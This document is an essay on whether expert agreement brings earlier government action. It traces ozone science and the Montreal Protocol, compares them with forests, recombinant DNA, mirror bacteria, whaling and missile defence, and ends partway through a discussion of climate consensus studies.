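In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust from NASA's rockets, theorised that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. They knew of little chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that CFCs would supply it. The atmospheric scientist Daniel Albritton, in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk on the science behind the protocol, divided their hypothesis into five steps:

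1. Industry releases far more chlorinated compounds than nature does.
2. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.
3. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle, and each fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before some other process removes it.
4. The thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground.
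5. The extra ultraviolet light harms people and many other living things.

The cycle consists of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom (O), which sunlight has split from another molecule. This forms O₂ and frees the chlorine. Together, the reactions destroy ozone without using up chlorine: O₃ + O → 2O₂. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a few parts per billion of it can affect ozone that is a thousand times more abundant.

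The chlorine cycle that destroys ozone needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful about 40 kilometres up and scarce in the lower stratosphere. Scientists therefore expected the largest percentage losses at that height. They also knew that methane would slow the destruction by reacting with chlorine to form hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, and that carbon dioxide would slow it by cooling the stratosphere. Forecasts of ozone loss therefore depended partly on how fast these gases were expected to accumulate.

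### Knowledge and decisions, 1974 to 1988

| Date | What scientists reported | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences forecasts an eventual ozone loss of about 7% | |
| 1978 | | The United States bans non-essential CFC sprays |
| 1979 | The Academy raises its forecast to 16.5% | |
| 1982 | The Academy lowers its forecast to 5–9% | |
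| 1984 | The Academy lowers its forecast to 2–4% | |
| March 1985 | | 34 countries agree on the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | |
| 1986 | The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and NASA publish an international assessment | Negotiations on limits begin late in the year |
| September 1987 | An expedition studies the hole from the air | 24 countries and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol |
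| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports that ozone has declined over the northern hemisphere | |

*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) dates the American ban on CFC spray cans to 1978, when three federal agencies banned non-essential CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products. Albritton dated the ban to 1974, but that was the year of the ozone-depletion hypothesis. By 1978, almost every American company had already switched away from CFC sprays. Consumers had organised boycotts, Oregon and two cities had passed their own bans, and SC Johnson and other firms had advertised against their competitors' CFC sprays.

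*The scientific consensus* (Christie, 2009) quotes an earlier study's remark that scientists in 1978 agreed only that CFCs were "a potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger". That was enough to justify a ban on CFCs in aerosols such as hairspray. The substitutes were so cheap that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched largely of its own accord, so a government could find the ban worth its cost without thinking ozone loss very likely. CFCs in refrigerators were much harder to replace, and the ban did not cover them.

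The National Academy's four forecasts in the table all assumed that emissions would stay roughly constant. The predicted ozone losses more than doubled and then fell by at least three-quarters, mainly because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and adding reactions they had missed. According to Christie, as the predicted losses shrank, the wider scientific community came to see ozone depletion as less serious, but still a potential problem. Governments agreed on the Vienna Convention about a year after the lowest estimate. If they had simply responded to the size of the expected harm, they would have negotiated a treaty around 1979, when the predicted loss was largest.

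CFC emissions levelled off after 1974 and dipped slightly as Americans gave up CFC sprays, and for a while the problem seemed to be going away. By the mid-1980s, worldwide production was again growing by several per cent a year. Albritton counted this growth as one of the main reasons governments returned to the subject.

UNEP had meanwhile begun writing internal reports on ozone in 1975 and set up a programme in 1977 (Franz 1997, *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*). The Vienna Convention that followed committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring and to adopt policies against activities that might harm the ozone layer. It set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect ozone.

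### What scientists told the negotiators

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had an unusually large scientific assessment to draw on. From 1984, NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) led a joint review with WMO, UNEP, the German research ministry, the European Commission and others. WMO published the result in 1986 as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, in three volumes totalling nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick put the number of scientists involved at about 150, and Albritton at about 200. Negotiators also received a short summary of the science, UNEP's *Possible Effects of Man's Activities on the Ozone Layer and Climate* (1986), which eight people had drafted at a two-day meeting in London.

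The scientists forecast how ozone would change under different paths of CFC emissions. Albritton reported that if emissions grew by 3 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 25 years, the average ozone column (all the ozone above a point on the ground) would shrink by about 10 per cent in less than 75 years. If governments froze emissions instead, the average loss over 75 years would be no more than about 2 per cent. UNEP's summary, which used a freeze at 1980 levels, predicted essentially no change in the global average.

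These reassuring figures for a freeze depended on methane and carbon dioxide continuing to rise. The scientists assumed that methane would keep increasing, although nobody fully understood why it was. Negotiators were therefore relying on other pollutants to offset the effects of CFCs.

The predicted losses also varied widely by latitude, which the averages did not show. Under a freeze, modellers expected the ozone column to shrink by less than 1 per cent at the equator, 4 per cent at 40°N (roughly the latitude of Madrid and New York) and as much as 7 per cent at 60°N (roughly that of Oslo and Helsinki). Albritton thought this was perhaps the most telling thing the negotiators heard. The losses predicted for the north were well outside the range of natural variation and would affect many of the countries that made CFCs.

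The predicted effects also varied with height. Even with a freeze on CFCs, the upper stratosphere might lose 25 per cent of its ozone, compared with natural variation there of about 3 per cent. It would also cool by about 5°C, which could alter air circulation. Lower down, ozone would increase and help warm the surface, because it acts as a greenhouse gas there.

CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, which strengthened the case against waiting. Ozone would keep declining for some years even if all CFC production stopped at once, and Albritton explained that a modest cut now would achieve more in the long run than a drastic one later. If a government waited until ozone losses were unmistakable, those losses would continue for decades after it acted.

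Albritton concluded that a freeze would probably keep the average ozone loss acceptable, but that keeping the effects acceptable everywhere would require a substantial reduction. He considered losses at high latitudes and altitudes acceptable if they were no greater than natural variation, and surface warming acceptable if it was less than a quarter of what carbon dioxide would cause. These thresholds are value judgements, though reasonable ones. Someone who cared only about the global average could have accepted every forecast and still voted for a freeze rather than a reduction.

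### What the measurements could not settle

Observations could not yet confirm the forecasts. UNEP's summary reported no significant trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1984, which it said was consistent with the models, since they predicted little change so far once they included all the relevant gases. The lack of a trend therefore did not count against the hypothesis, and only weakly supported it. Benedick recalled that the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground actually showed a decrease.

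The newest data looked worse, but scientists disagreed about how much to trust them. A network of ground instruments called Dobson spectrophotometers, set up in 1958, showed that total ozone had risen in the 1960s, held steady in the 1970s and fallen by about 4 per cent in the 1980s. Other ground measurements showed a fall of about 7.5 per cent above 30 kilometres, mostly since 1980. A NASA satellite launched in 1978 showed a 13 per cent fall above 30 kilometres at high latitudes, more than the chlorine models predicted.

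One group of scientists at Montreal pointed out that ozone was declining at about the heights and latitudes predicted by theory. Another group replied that dust from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón could have distorted ground-based readings of ozone at high altitude, that the satellite's sensors drifted, and that six or seven years were too few to establish a trend. Albritton reported that the scientists reached no consensus.

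The hole was a bigger surprise. British scientists working at Halley Bay in Antarctica found that ozone there each September and October was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. According to Benedick, they hesitated to publish a result that seemed too fantastic, and the computers that processed satellite data had been rejecting similar readings as errors. Japanese scientists had reported seasonal depletion the year before but, according to Andersen and colleagues, did not appreciate its significance. Joseph Farman, who led the British group, confidently blamed CFCs, but Andersen and colleagues think he went beyond his evidence.

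Many atmospheric scientists were more cautious, because existing models had not predicted the hole and could not explain it. Much of the ozone had disappeared from the lower stratosphere, where free oxygen atoms are scarce and the two-reaction cycle should have been slow. UNEP's summary listed chemical reactions and a change in atmospheric circulation as possible causes. Until scientists knew which was responsible, they could not tell whether the hole was an early sign of worldwide ozone loss or was peculiar to Antarctica.

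Scientists now know that the Antarctic ozone hole has a chemical cause and also depends on the weather. Clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold inside the polar vortex, a ring of wind that circles Antarctica. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into other forms. When the sun returns, these forms destroy ozone quickly through reactions that do not need free oxygen atoms.

Some of the advice given to negotiators in 1986 was too reassuring. Earlier researchers had worried about a "chlorine catastrophe", in which ozone would suddenly start to fall much faster once chlorine passed a certain level. UNEP's summary reported that improved models made this seem unlikely for at least eighty years. It discussed the Antarctic ozone hole separately, as a puzzle, but Benedick described the hole as this kind of sudden response. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural level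 of 0.6 parts per billion to about two with no visible effect, and then ozone collapsed.

Because scientists had not agreed on either the trends or the ozone hole, nobody offered them to the conference as reasons for the treaty. Albritton's account shows only what the formal case contained. Ministers and voters had seen pictures of the hole, and delegates could have worried about it without mentioning it in their speeches. In Haas's theory, the hole is the kind of shock that leads officials to consult their experts.

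Benedick said that the arguments for controlling CFCs rested on "unproven scientific theories", while Albritton thought theory could justify some strong predictions. The two descriptions are compatible. Few of the relevant scientists doubted in 1987 that CFCs reached the stratosphere, released chlorine there and destroyed ozone, and the Academy had predicted ozone loss in all four of its central forecasts. But scientists were unsure of the size of the loss, disagreed about whether it had been detected and had not explained the ozone hole. Radoslav Dimitrov distinguishes between knowing a problem's extent and knowing its causes, and governments knew much more about the causes.

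### A treaty that expected to change

The protocol covered the long-lived CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Halons destroy ozone even more efficiently than CFCs. In Albritton's outline, the parties would freeze CFCs at their 1986 level by 1990, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level by 1994 and 50 per cent by 1999.

The science supported a substantial cut, but not 50 per cent in particular. Nobody knew how many countries would join, and if enough stayed out and kept increasing their CFC use, the cut to 80 per cent might only freeze worldwide use. Even the second cut might be needed just to stop global growth. According to Albritton, most of the scientists who gave advice still felt that the policy matched what they had said.

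The protocol also required regular scientific reviews. Scientists would complete a major assessment in 1989, and governments would meet in 1990 to decide whether the limits were still appropriate. By then they expected to have better models of the differences between latitudes, two and a half more years of measurements and an explanation of the ozone hole. In 1988 UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, organised four panels on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Andersen and colleagues credit him with protecting the panels' findings from political censorship.

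The reviews made it easier to sign while the science was unfinished, because governments did not have to agree on how the reviews would turn out. A government that doubted the forecasts could expect the reviews to show that the forecasts were wrong, while one that feared worse could expect them to justify deeper cuts. The initial cuts did not depend on new findings, however, so firms had to start looking for substitutes immediately.

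### Did the 1988 panel settle the matter?

While diplomats worked out the final compromises in Montreal, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 airliner near or into the ozone hole to measure the gases there. They announced their first results about two weeks after the signing. Chlorine levels were high, and the seasonal loss of ozone was the worst so far.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined the expedition's measurements and all the earlier ones, reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986. Benedick told the Senate that CFCs and halons were now implicated "beyond dispute", in the north as well as over Antarctica. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, comparing the ozone case with climate policy and citing Karen Litfin's research, denied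 that the panel had settled the causes.

In its summary, the panel said that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the ozone loss inside the Antarctic vortex. For the northern decline, it said only that trace gases, primarily CFCs, might be wholly or partly responsible. Benedick was therefore close to the truth about Antarctica but overstated the case for the north, where Grundmann's doubt is justified.

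On either view, governments signed the treaty in 1987 before the panel reported. The report matters more for the 1990 London meeting, where governments strengthened the treaty and extended it to further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. By then they had a well-supported explanation for the ozone hole, measurements showing that ozone had declined in the north, and good reason to think that the models had underestimated the danger. The first cuts were clearly precautionary, but the later phase-out was a response to observed damage as well as to forecasts.

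### Why did governments agree?

By 1987, scientists had known the basic chemistry for 13 years, so it alone cannot explain why governments acted when they did. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas credited an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. He based the article on more than 35 interviews and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. Members of the community gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded some officials individually and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Above all, Haas argued, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the situation for every other government and firm.

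This explains why the American government pressed for strong controls while the European Community resisted them. But Haas counted policymakers as members of the epistemic community, which weakens the explanation. If an official who already wants controls belongs to the community, the community has influence over that official's department partly by definition. To show that scientists changed policy, we would want to know what the officials believed before they met the scientists.

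In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Litfin gave more weight to how knowledge brokers framed the research. She argued that the accepted facts did not dictate a policy, and that brokers close to government selected and presented them in ways that made early cuts seem prudent. For a freeze, respectable models forecast little change in the global average but a 7 per cent loss at 60°N, so a delegate who opposed cuts could quote the first figure and one who wanted them could quote the second. Litfin also thought that the ozone hole created a sense of crisis that favoured precaution, even though negotiators had formally set the hole aside.

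Litfin's explanation accounts better than Haas's for how an uncertain forecast led to a demand for cuts. It is harder to test, however, because an observer who knows the outcome can usually find a framing that seems to have produced it. Opponents of cuts had their own framing, in which CFCs were essential and had no substitutes. Litfin still needs to explain why the framing that favored cuts prevailed in 1987 but not in 1980.

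Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the authority of the scientific assessment as one reason. When national bodies produced separate reviews, a government could choose whichever suited it. The WMO-NASA assessment brought most of the leading researchers into one review, which made it harder for a delegation to dispute the basic science. Albritton likewise thought policymakers valued the assessment because it was authoritative, international and comprehensive, and he called it the real foundation of the advice given at Montreal.

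Governments disagreed about controls despite the assessment. The European Commission had helped to organise it, yet Benedick regarded the European Community as the main opponent of controls. Company executives sat on some European delegations, and he recalled finding an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. According to Benedick, opposing governments argued mainly that alternatives to CFCs were unavailable or too expensive. We would expect this if the assessment had made the chemistry harder to dispute, although Andersen and colleagues report that the British producer ICI was slow to accept the science even after the signing.

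American industry's position had also changed. CFC producers had fought the hypothesis in the 1970s, and one trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. In 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international cap on the growth of emissions. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided in 1986 to revive that research. Many observers suspected that the company wanted regulation to create a market for its substitutes.

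DuPont's commercial interest made a treaty easier to negotiate but does not fully explain the result. The company had asked for a cap on growth, but governments agreed to halve emissions. The substitutes were also not ready. A team of experts that the US Environmental Protection Agency assembled in 1987 estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. In 1988 the industry still did not expect commercial quantities of HFC-134a, a leading replacement in refrigerators, before 1993. Producers moved faster once the protocol had guaranteed a market, and by 1989 DuPont was promising to start production by the end of 1990.

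Parson's explanation fits the timing best, because the assessment appeared just before serious negotiations began. But the ozone hole appeared at almost the same time, and emissions grew and DuPont changed its position in those years too. A single treaty is not enough to separate their effects cleanly. The assessment can explain why negotiators stopped arguing about whether chlorine destroys ozone, but they also needed somebody to argue for cuts, as Haas and Litfin describe, and some prospect of doing without CFCs.

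### The ozone layer now

The scheduled reviews have continued since. Governments have amended the protocol five times. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported at the governments' November 2026 meeting in Kigali that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept to current policies.

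Weather can still enlarge the ozone hole in a particular year. NOAA (2026) and NASA announced in November that an unusually strong polar vortex had made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. A NASA ozone researcher estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

Hundreds of scientists have contributed to the latest assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which WMO and UNEP sponsor. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Besides the old questions about chlorine and polar ozone, it covers how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect the ozone layer.

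## Does more expert agreement bring earlier action?

Governments seem to need some knowledge of a danger before they can negotiate a treaty on it. Yet they agreed to halve their use of CFCs while scientists were still arguing over whether the ozone layer had thinned. They also failed to agree on a forest treaty, although experts had measured deforestation for decades. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov described this puzzle in *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003).

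Dimitrov thought the puzzle arose because researchers treated knowledge as a single quantity. He divided it into knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences, and pointed out that experts may know a lot about one and little about another. He concluded that reliable knowledge of cross-border consequences matters most for a treaty, and knowledge of the extent much less.

His reasoning rests on self-interest. Suppose satellite images show that a neighbouring country has cleared a third of its forest, and economists trace the clearing to beef subsidies. A government with both findings knows how much forest was cleared and why, but not whether its own farmers will suffer. If hydrologists then show that the clearing will dry up a shared river, the government has a reason to negotiate, even if the estimate of the cleared area is rough.

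### Ozone and forests

Dimitrov tested the idea by comparing ozone with deforestation, using international scientific assessments, records of meetings, and interviews with scientists and policymakers.

In 1987, scientists knew least about the extent of ozone loss. They knew more about its causes, and they knew how the extra ultraviolet light would harm people and crops. They also knew that CFCs spread around the world wherever a factory releases them, so every government could see that other countries' emissions threatened its own citizens. Doctors could predict how a given loss of ozone would affect people, but forecasts of the loss itself had varied widely.

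Experts knew the extent and causes of deforestation better than its consequences. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the tropics lost about 15 million hectares of forest a year in the 1980s. It relied partly on governments' figures, but hardly anyone disputed that tropical forests were shrinking fast. Researchers broadly agreed that people were clearing land for crops and pasture, felling timber, and responding to policies that rewarded both. The best-documented harms, such as soil erosion, occurred near the felled trees. Clearing forests also releases carbon dioxide, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1990 estimate of emissions from land-use change ranged widely, from 0.6 to 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

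G7 leaders called for a forest agreement in 1990. At Rio two years later, governments settled for a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. Further talks produced a permanent UN forum in 2000, but no convention.

Dimitrov acknowledged that the two cases also differ in costs, power and interests. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some hoped to sell the substitutes. A forest convention would restrict how countries use their own land, and Malaysia and India led the opposition to it at Rio, citing sovereignty. In *The role of expertise in governance processes*, Grundmann also took the view that national interests and sovereignty matter as much in such negotiations as claims to know what is good for the world.

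The comparison also leaves unclear whether governments lacked knowledge of cross-border harm from deforestation or whether there was less of it. If most of the damage is local, further research will not give other countries a reason to sign. The carbon evidence offers a partial test. By 2007 the climate panel had attributed about 17 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions to forestry, mainly deforestation. That December the UN General Assembly adopted another non-binding instrument on forests, while climate negotiators in Bali began work on paying countries to clear less forest. Better knowledge of a cross-border harm encouraged cooperation, as Dimitrov would expect, but the offer of payment suggests that cost had also been an obstacle.

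Dietz (2015), in *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment*, compared two successful negotiations, on ozone and on long-lived pollutants such as DDT, with two failures, on forests and on Arctic haze, the polluted air that drifts north from industrial regions. He found that governments tolerate scientific uncertainty better when only the benefits of acting are uncertain and they expect the costs to be low. For example, many countries had already restricted DDT at home before negotiating a treaty, so the treaty required little more of them.

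Dimitrov's and Dietz's explanations both fit the ozone and forest cases. Telling them apart requires a case of an expensive measure against a well-understood danger, or of a cheap measure against a poorly understood one. Climate change is the obvious candidate for the first kind, and biologists have provided two examples of the second.

### Two warnings from biologists

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten others published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*, asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. They admitted that they were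 judging potential risks and had few data.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They disagreed about how dangerous the work was. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. Most participants still accepted that a few experiments should wait and that other research should resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it began to relax them within a few years as the evidence proved reassuring.

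The guidelines came less than two years after the letter, although the scientists agreed on little more than the possibility of harm. The pause they asked for was also easy to put in place, because the people who wanted it ran many of the laboratories, a single agency could withhold money from much of the research, and there was hardly any industry to object. Nobody had the reassuring results in 1974, so they do not show that the pause was a mistake.

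The other warning concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

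Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, and they resist being cut up, a step that normally helps start an immune response. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could live on simple nutrients that have no mirror form, as *E. coli* can. The group could not rule out that such a bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

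Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, summarised this as a warning of an existential risk to humanity, but the scientists were more careful. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and widespread harm plausible. Most of the 38 had begun as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. By giving up that ambition, they came closer than any of Haas's examples to the integrity he expected of an epistemic community.

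Other experts dispute how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and says that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat. A September 2025 workshop (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026) left most of the main questions open, including how immune systems would react and whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild. One participant noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

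Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues did not want to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, because these may make useful drugs. The dispute is over building a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It could make those drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Dietz's finding would lead us to expect roughly this pattern. Researchers readily give up mirror bacteria because they see little use for them, but they argue over the ribosome, which they might want.

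The warning has so far produced more advice than law. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. The World Health Organization published a set of questions and answers in February 2026. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines". In July, biosecurity specialists were still suggesting a global moratorium as a sensible first step. Binding rules may yet follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes researchers' earlier voluntary pause on work with dangerous viruses, after which the US government developed its own policies.

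With mirror life, governments cannot easily follow the Montreal Protocol's approach of starting with modest limits and tightening them as evidence arrives. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are few reliable early warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. A conditional commitment, which takes effect only when a stated warning sign appears, would help little if that sign were the organism itself. An earlier sign, such as a mirror ribosome, might work, but to choose one governments would have to settle the point on which the scientists are divided.

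### Whales and missiles

Governments have also gone further than their experts advised. The International Whaling Commission administers a 1946 convention that grew out of earlier agreements among whaling companies, according to *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993). In 1963, three population specialists advised the Commission to protect blue and humpback whales and sharply reduce the catch of fin whales. Catches took several more years to fall to roughly the level they recommended.

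The cetologists had more success in 1974, when the Commission adopted a procedure that set limits for each stock of whales and protected the most depleted ones. In 1982 it voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, although its Scientific Committee had not recommended a blanket ban. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992) found that American efforts to make other countries comply were central to both decisions. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) credits better scientific advice with the move towards conservation, but describes the later Commission as "hijacked" by the environmental movement, whose dispute with the whalers had become a dispute about values.

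The word "hijacked" is partisan, since someone who distrusted the stock estimates, or thought it wrong to kill whales at all, could regard the moratorium as a sensible correction. Either way, the cetologists' agreement does not explain the moratorium. Haas listed whaling among the cases in which experts framed an issue and so brought about the outcomes they preferred. This fits 1974 better than 1982, when the moratorium was stricter than the cetologists advised.

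The American government adopted one group of experts' ideas about nuclear arms while other experts opposed them. Many arms control specialists thought that if one superpower built defences against missiles, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Other strategists and physicists disagreed, and in 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of blocking a missile defence system. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, showed that even the arms control community was made up of factions, which found common ground against their rivals. The government nevertheless took the community's ideas into the negotiations with the Soviet Union that led to the 1972 treaty.

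Adler's study suggests that experts need to agree enough to offer a government a usable policy, which may require far less agreement than a consensus across their field. The treaty was probably also attractive because it saved both sides the expense of large defences. A government that had wanted those defences could have found respectable experts to support building them.

### Comparing the cases

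| Case | What experts agreed on | What they disputed | What was done, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | CFCs could carry chlorine to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there | The size of the loss, and whether it had begun | Governments agreed to halve CFC use in 1987 |
| Forests | Tropical forests were shrinking fast, mainly through clearing and logging | The size of the harm to other countries | Governments adopted non-binding texts in 1992 and 2007 |
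| Whaling | Hunting had badly depleted several species | How many whales remained, and how many people could safely catch | The Commission set stock-by-stock limits in 1974 and voted for a moratorium in 1982 |
| Missile defence | Within the arms control community, that defences would speed up the arms race | Outside it, whether this was true | The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 |
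| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments might be dangerous | How dangerous, and whether to restrict them | Scientists called for a pause in 1974; the main US funder issued guidelines in 1976 |
| Mirror bacteria | Among the 38, that catastrophe was plausible and the benefits small | How immune systems would respond, and whether to allow a mirror ribosome | Scientists called for a halt in 2024; international bodies issued advice in 2026 |

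Even six cases are useful, because a single counterexample can refute a universal claim. The recombinant DNA case shows that people can act before experts agree on the size of a danger. The whaling commission's delay in the 1960s shows that clear advice does not always bring prompt action, and its moratorium shows that governments can take a precaution their scientists have not requested.

We cannot estimate from these cases how much sooner governments would act if, say, 90 per cent of experts agreed instead of 60, because nobody polled experts in most of these fields at the time. The actions are also too different to compare by date, since a voluntary pause among laboratories is much easier to arrange than a treaty that restricts an industry. Researchers probably also favour memorable cases. They are unlikely to study a warning that governments ignored and that proved wrong, so we may be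 overestimating both the influence of experts and their accuracy.

Mirror bacteria come closest to a fairer test, in which agreement would grow while the danger and the cost stayed constant. According to BBC Science Focus, scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China later funded projects to create them, some as recently as 2019. By July 2026, a year and a half after 38 scientists published a detailed case against creating them, there were no known active projects. However, some projects may have ended for other reasons before that case was published, and the technology had also moved closer, which is partly why the scientists undertook the analysis.

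## Why did agreement on climate change not bring timely action?

Climate scientists agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the planet long before governments did much to limit it. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how large the warming would be, and scientists' central estimate is much the same today. Since 1979, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have almost doubled. Climate change is a well-understood danger that is expensive to prevent, a case missing from the comparison of ozone with forests.

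### Stronger science, higher emissions

The 1979 panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, asked how much the earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, a figure scientists call climate sensitivity. The panel compared the available models and estimated about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. A foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

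Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Rowlands recounts in *International Regime Formation* that in its first report, in 1990, the panel was certain that human emissions were adding to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and would warm the earth's surface. But it could not yet distinguish any warming so far from natural variation.

In the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but they did not name the level or accept binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding cuts only for industrialised countries, which were to bring their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012.

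In July 1997, before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound industrialised countries without setting commitments for developing ones over the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and his successor rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Governments failed to agree on a replacement at Copenhagen in 2009. In Paris in 2015 they agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but let each country choose its own emissions target.

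| Year | What scientists had concluded | What governments did | Fossil CO₂, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about 3°C | No international limits | About 20 |
| 1990 | Emissions would cause warming, but nobody had clearly detected it | Prepared to negotiate the 1992 convention | About 23 |
| 1997 | The evidence suggested a discernible human influence (1995) | Agreed on Kyoto, which the United States never ratified | About 24 |
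| 2015 | Humans had very probably caused most of the warming since 1951 (2013) | Agreed on Paris, with voluntary national targets | About 35 |
| 2026 | Human influence was unequivocal (2021) | The United States left the Paris Agreement | 38.2 (projected) |

Fossil CO2 emissions are 0.4 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Part of the fall is probably temporary, because the conflict in Iran has cut oil use. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which is still too little for a lasting decline in emissions. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, are set to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026).

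### What did the consensus studies count?

Several researchers have tried to measure scientific agreement by counting papers. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, the historian Naomi Oreskes (2004) classified 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 by their position on the claim that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. She judged that 75 per cent accepted the claim, openly or by implication, 25 per cent took no position, and none rejected it.

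The figure of 97 per cent comes from John Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They rated 11,944 abstracts against the claim that humans are causing global warming. Of these, 3,896 endorsed the claim, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain and 7,930 took no position. Without the abstracts that took no position, the calculation is:

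3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 97.1 per cent

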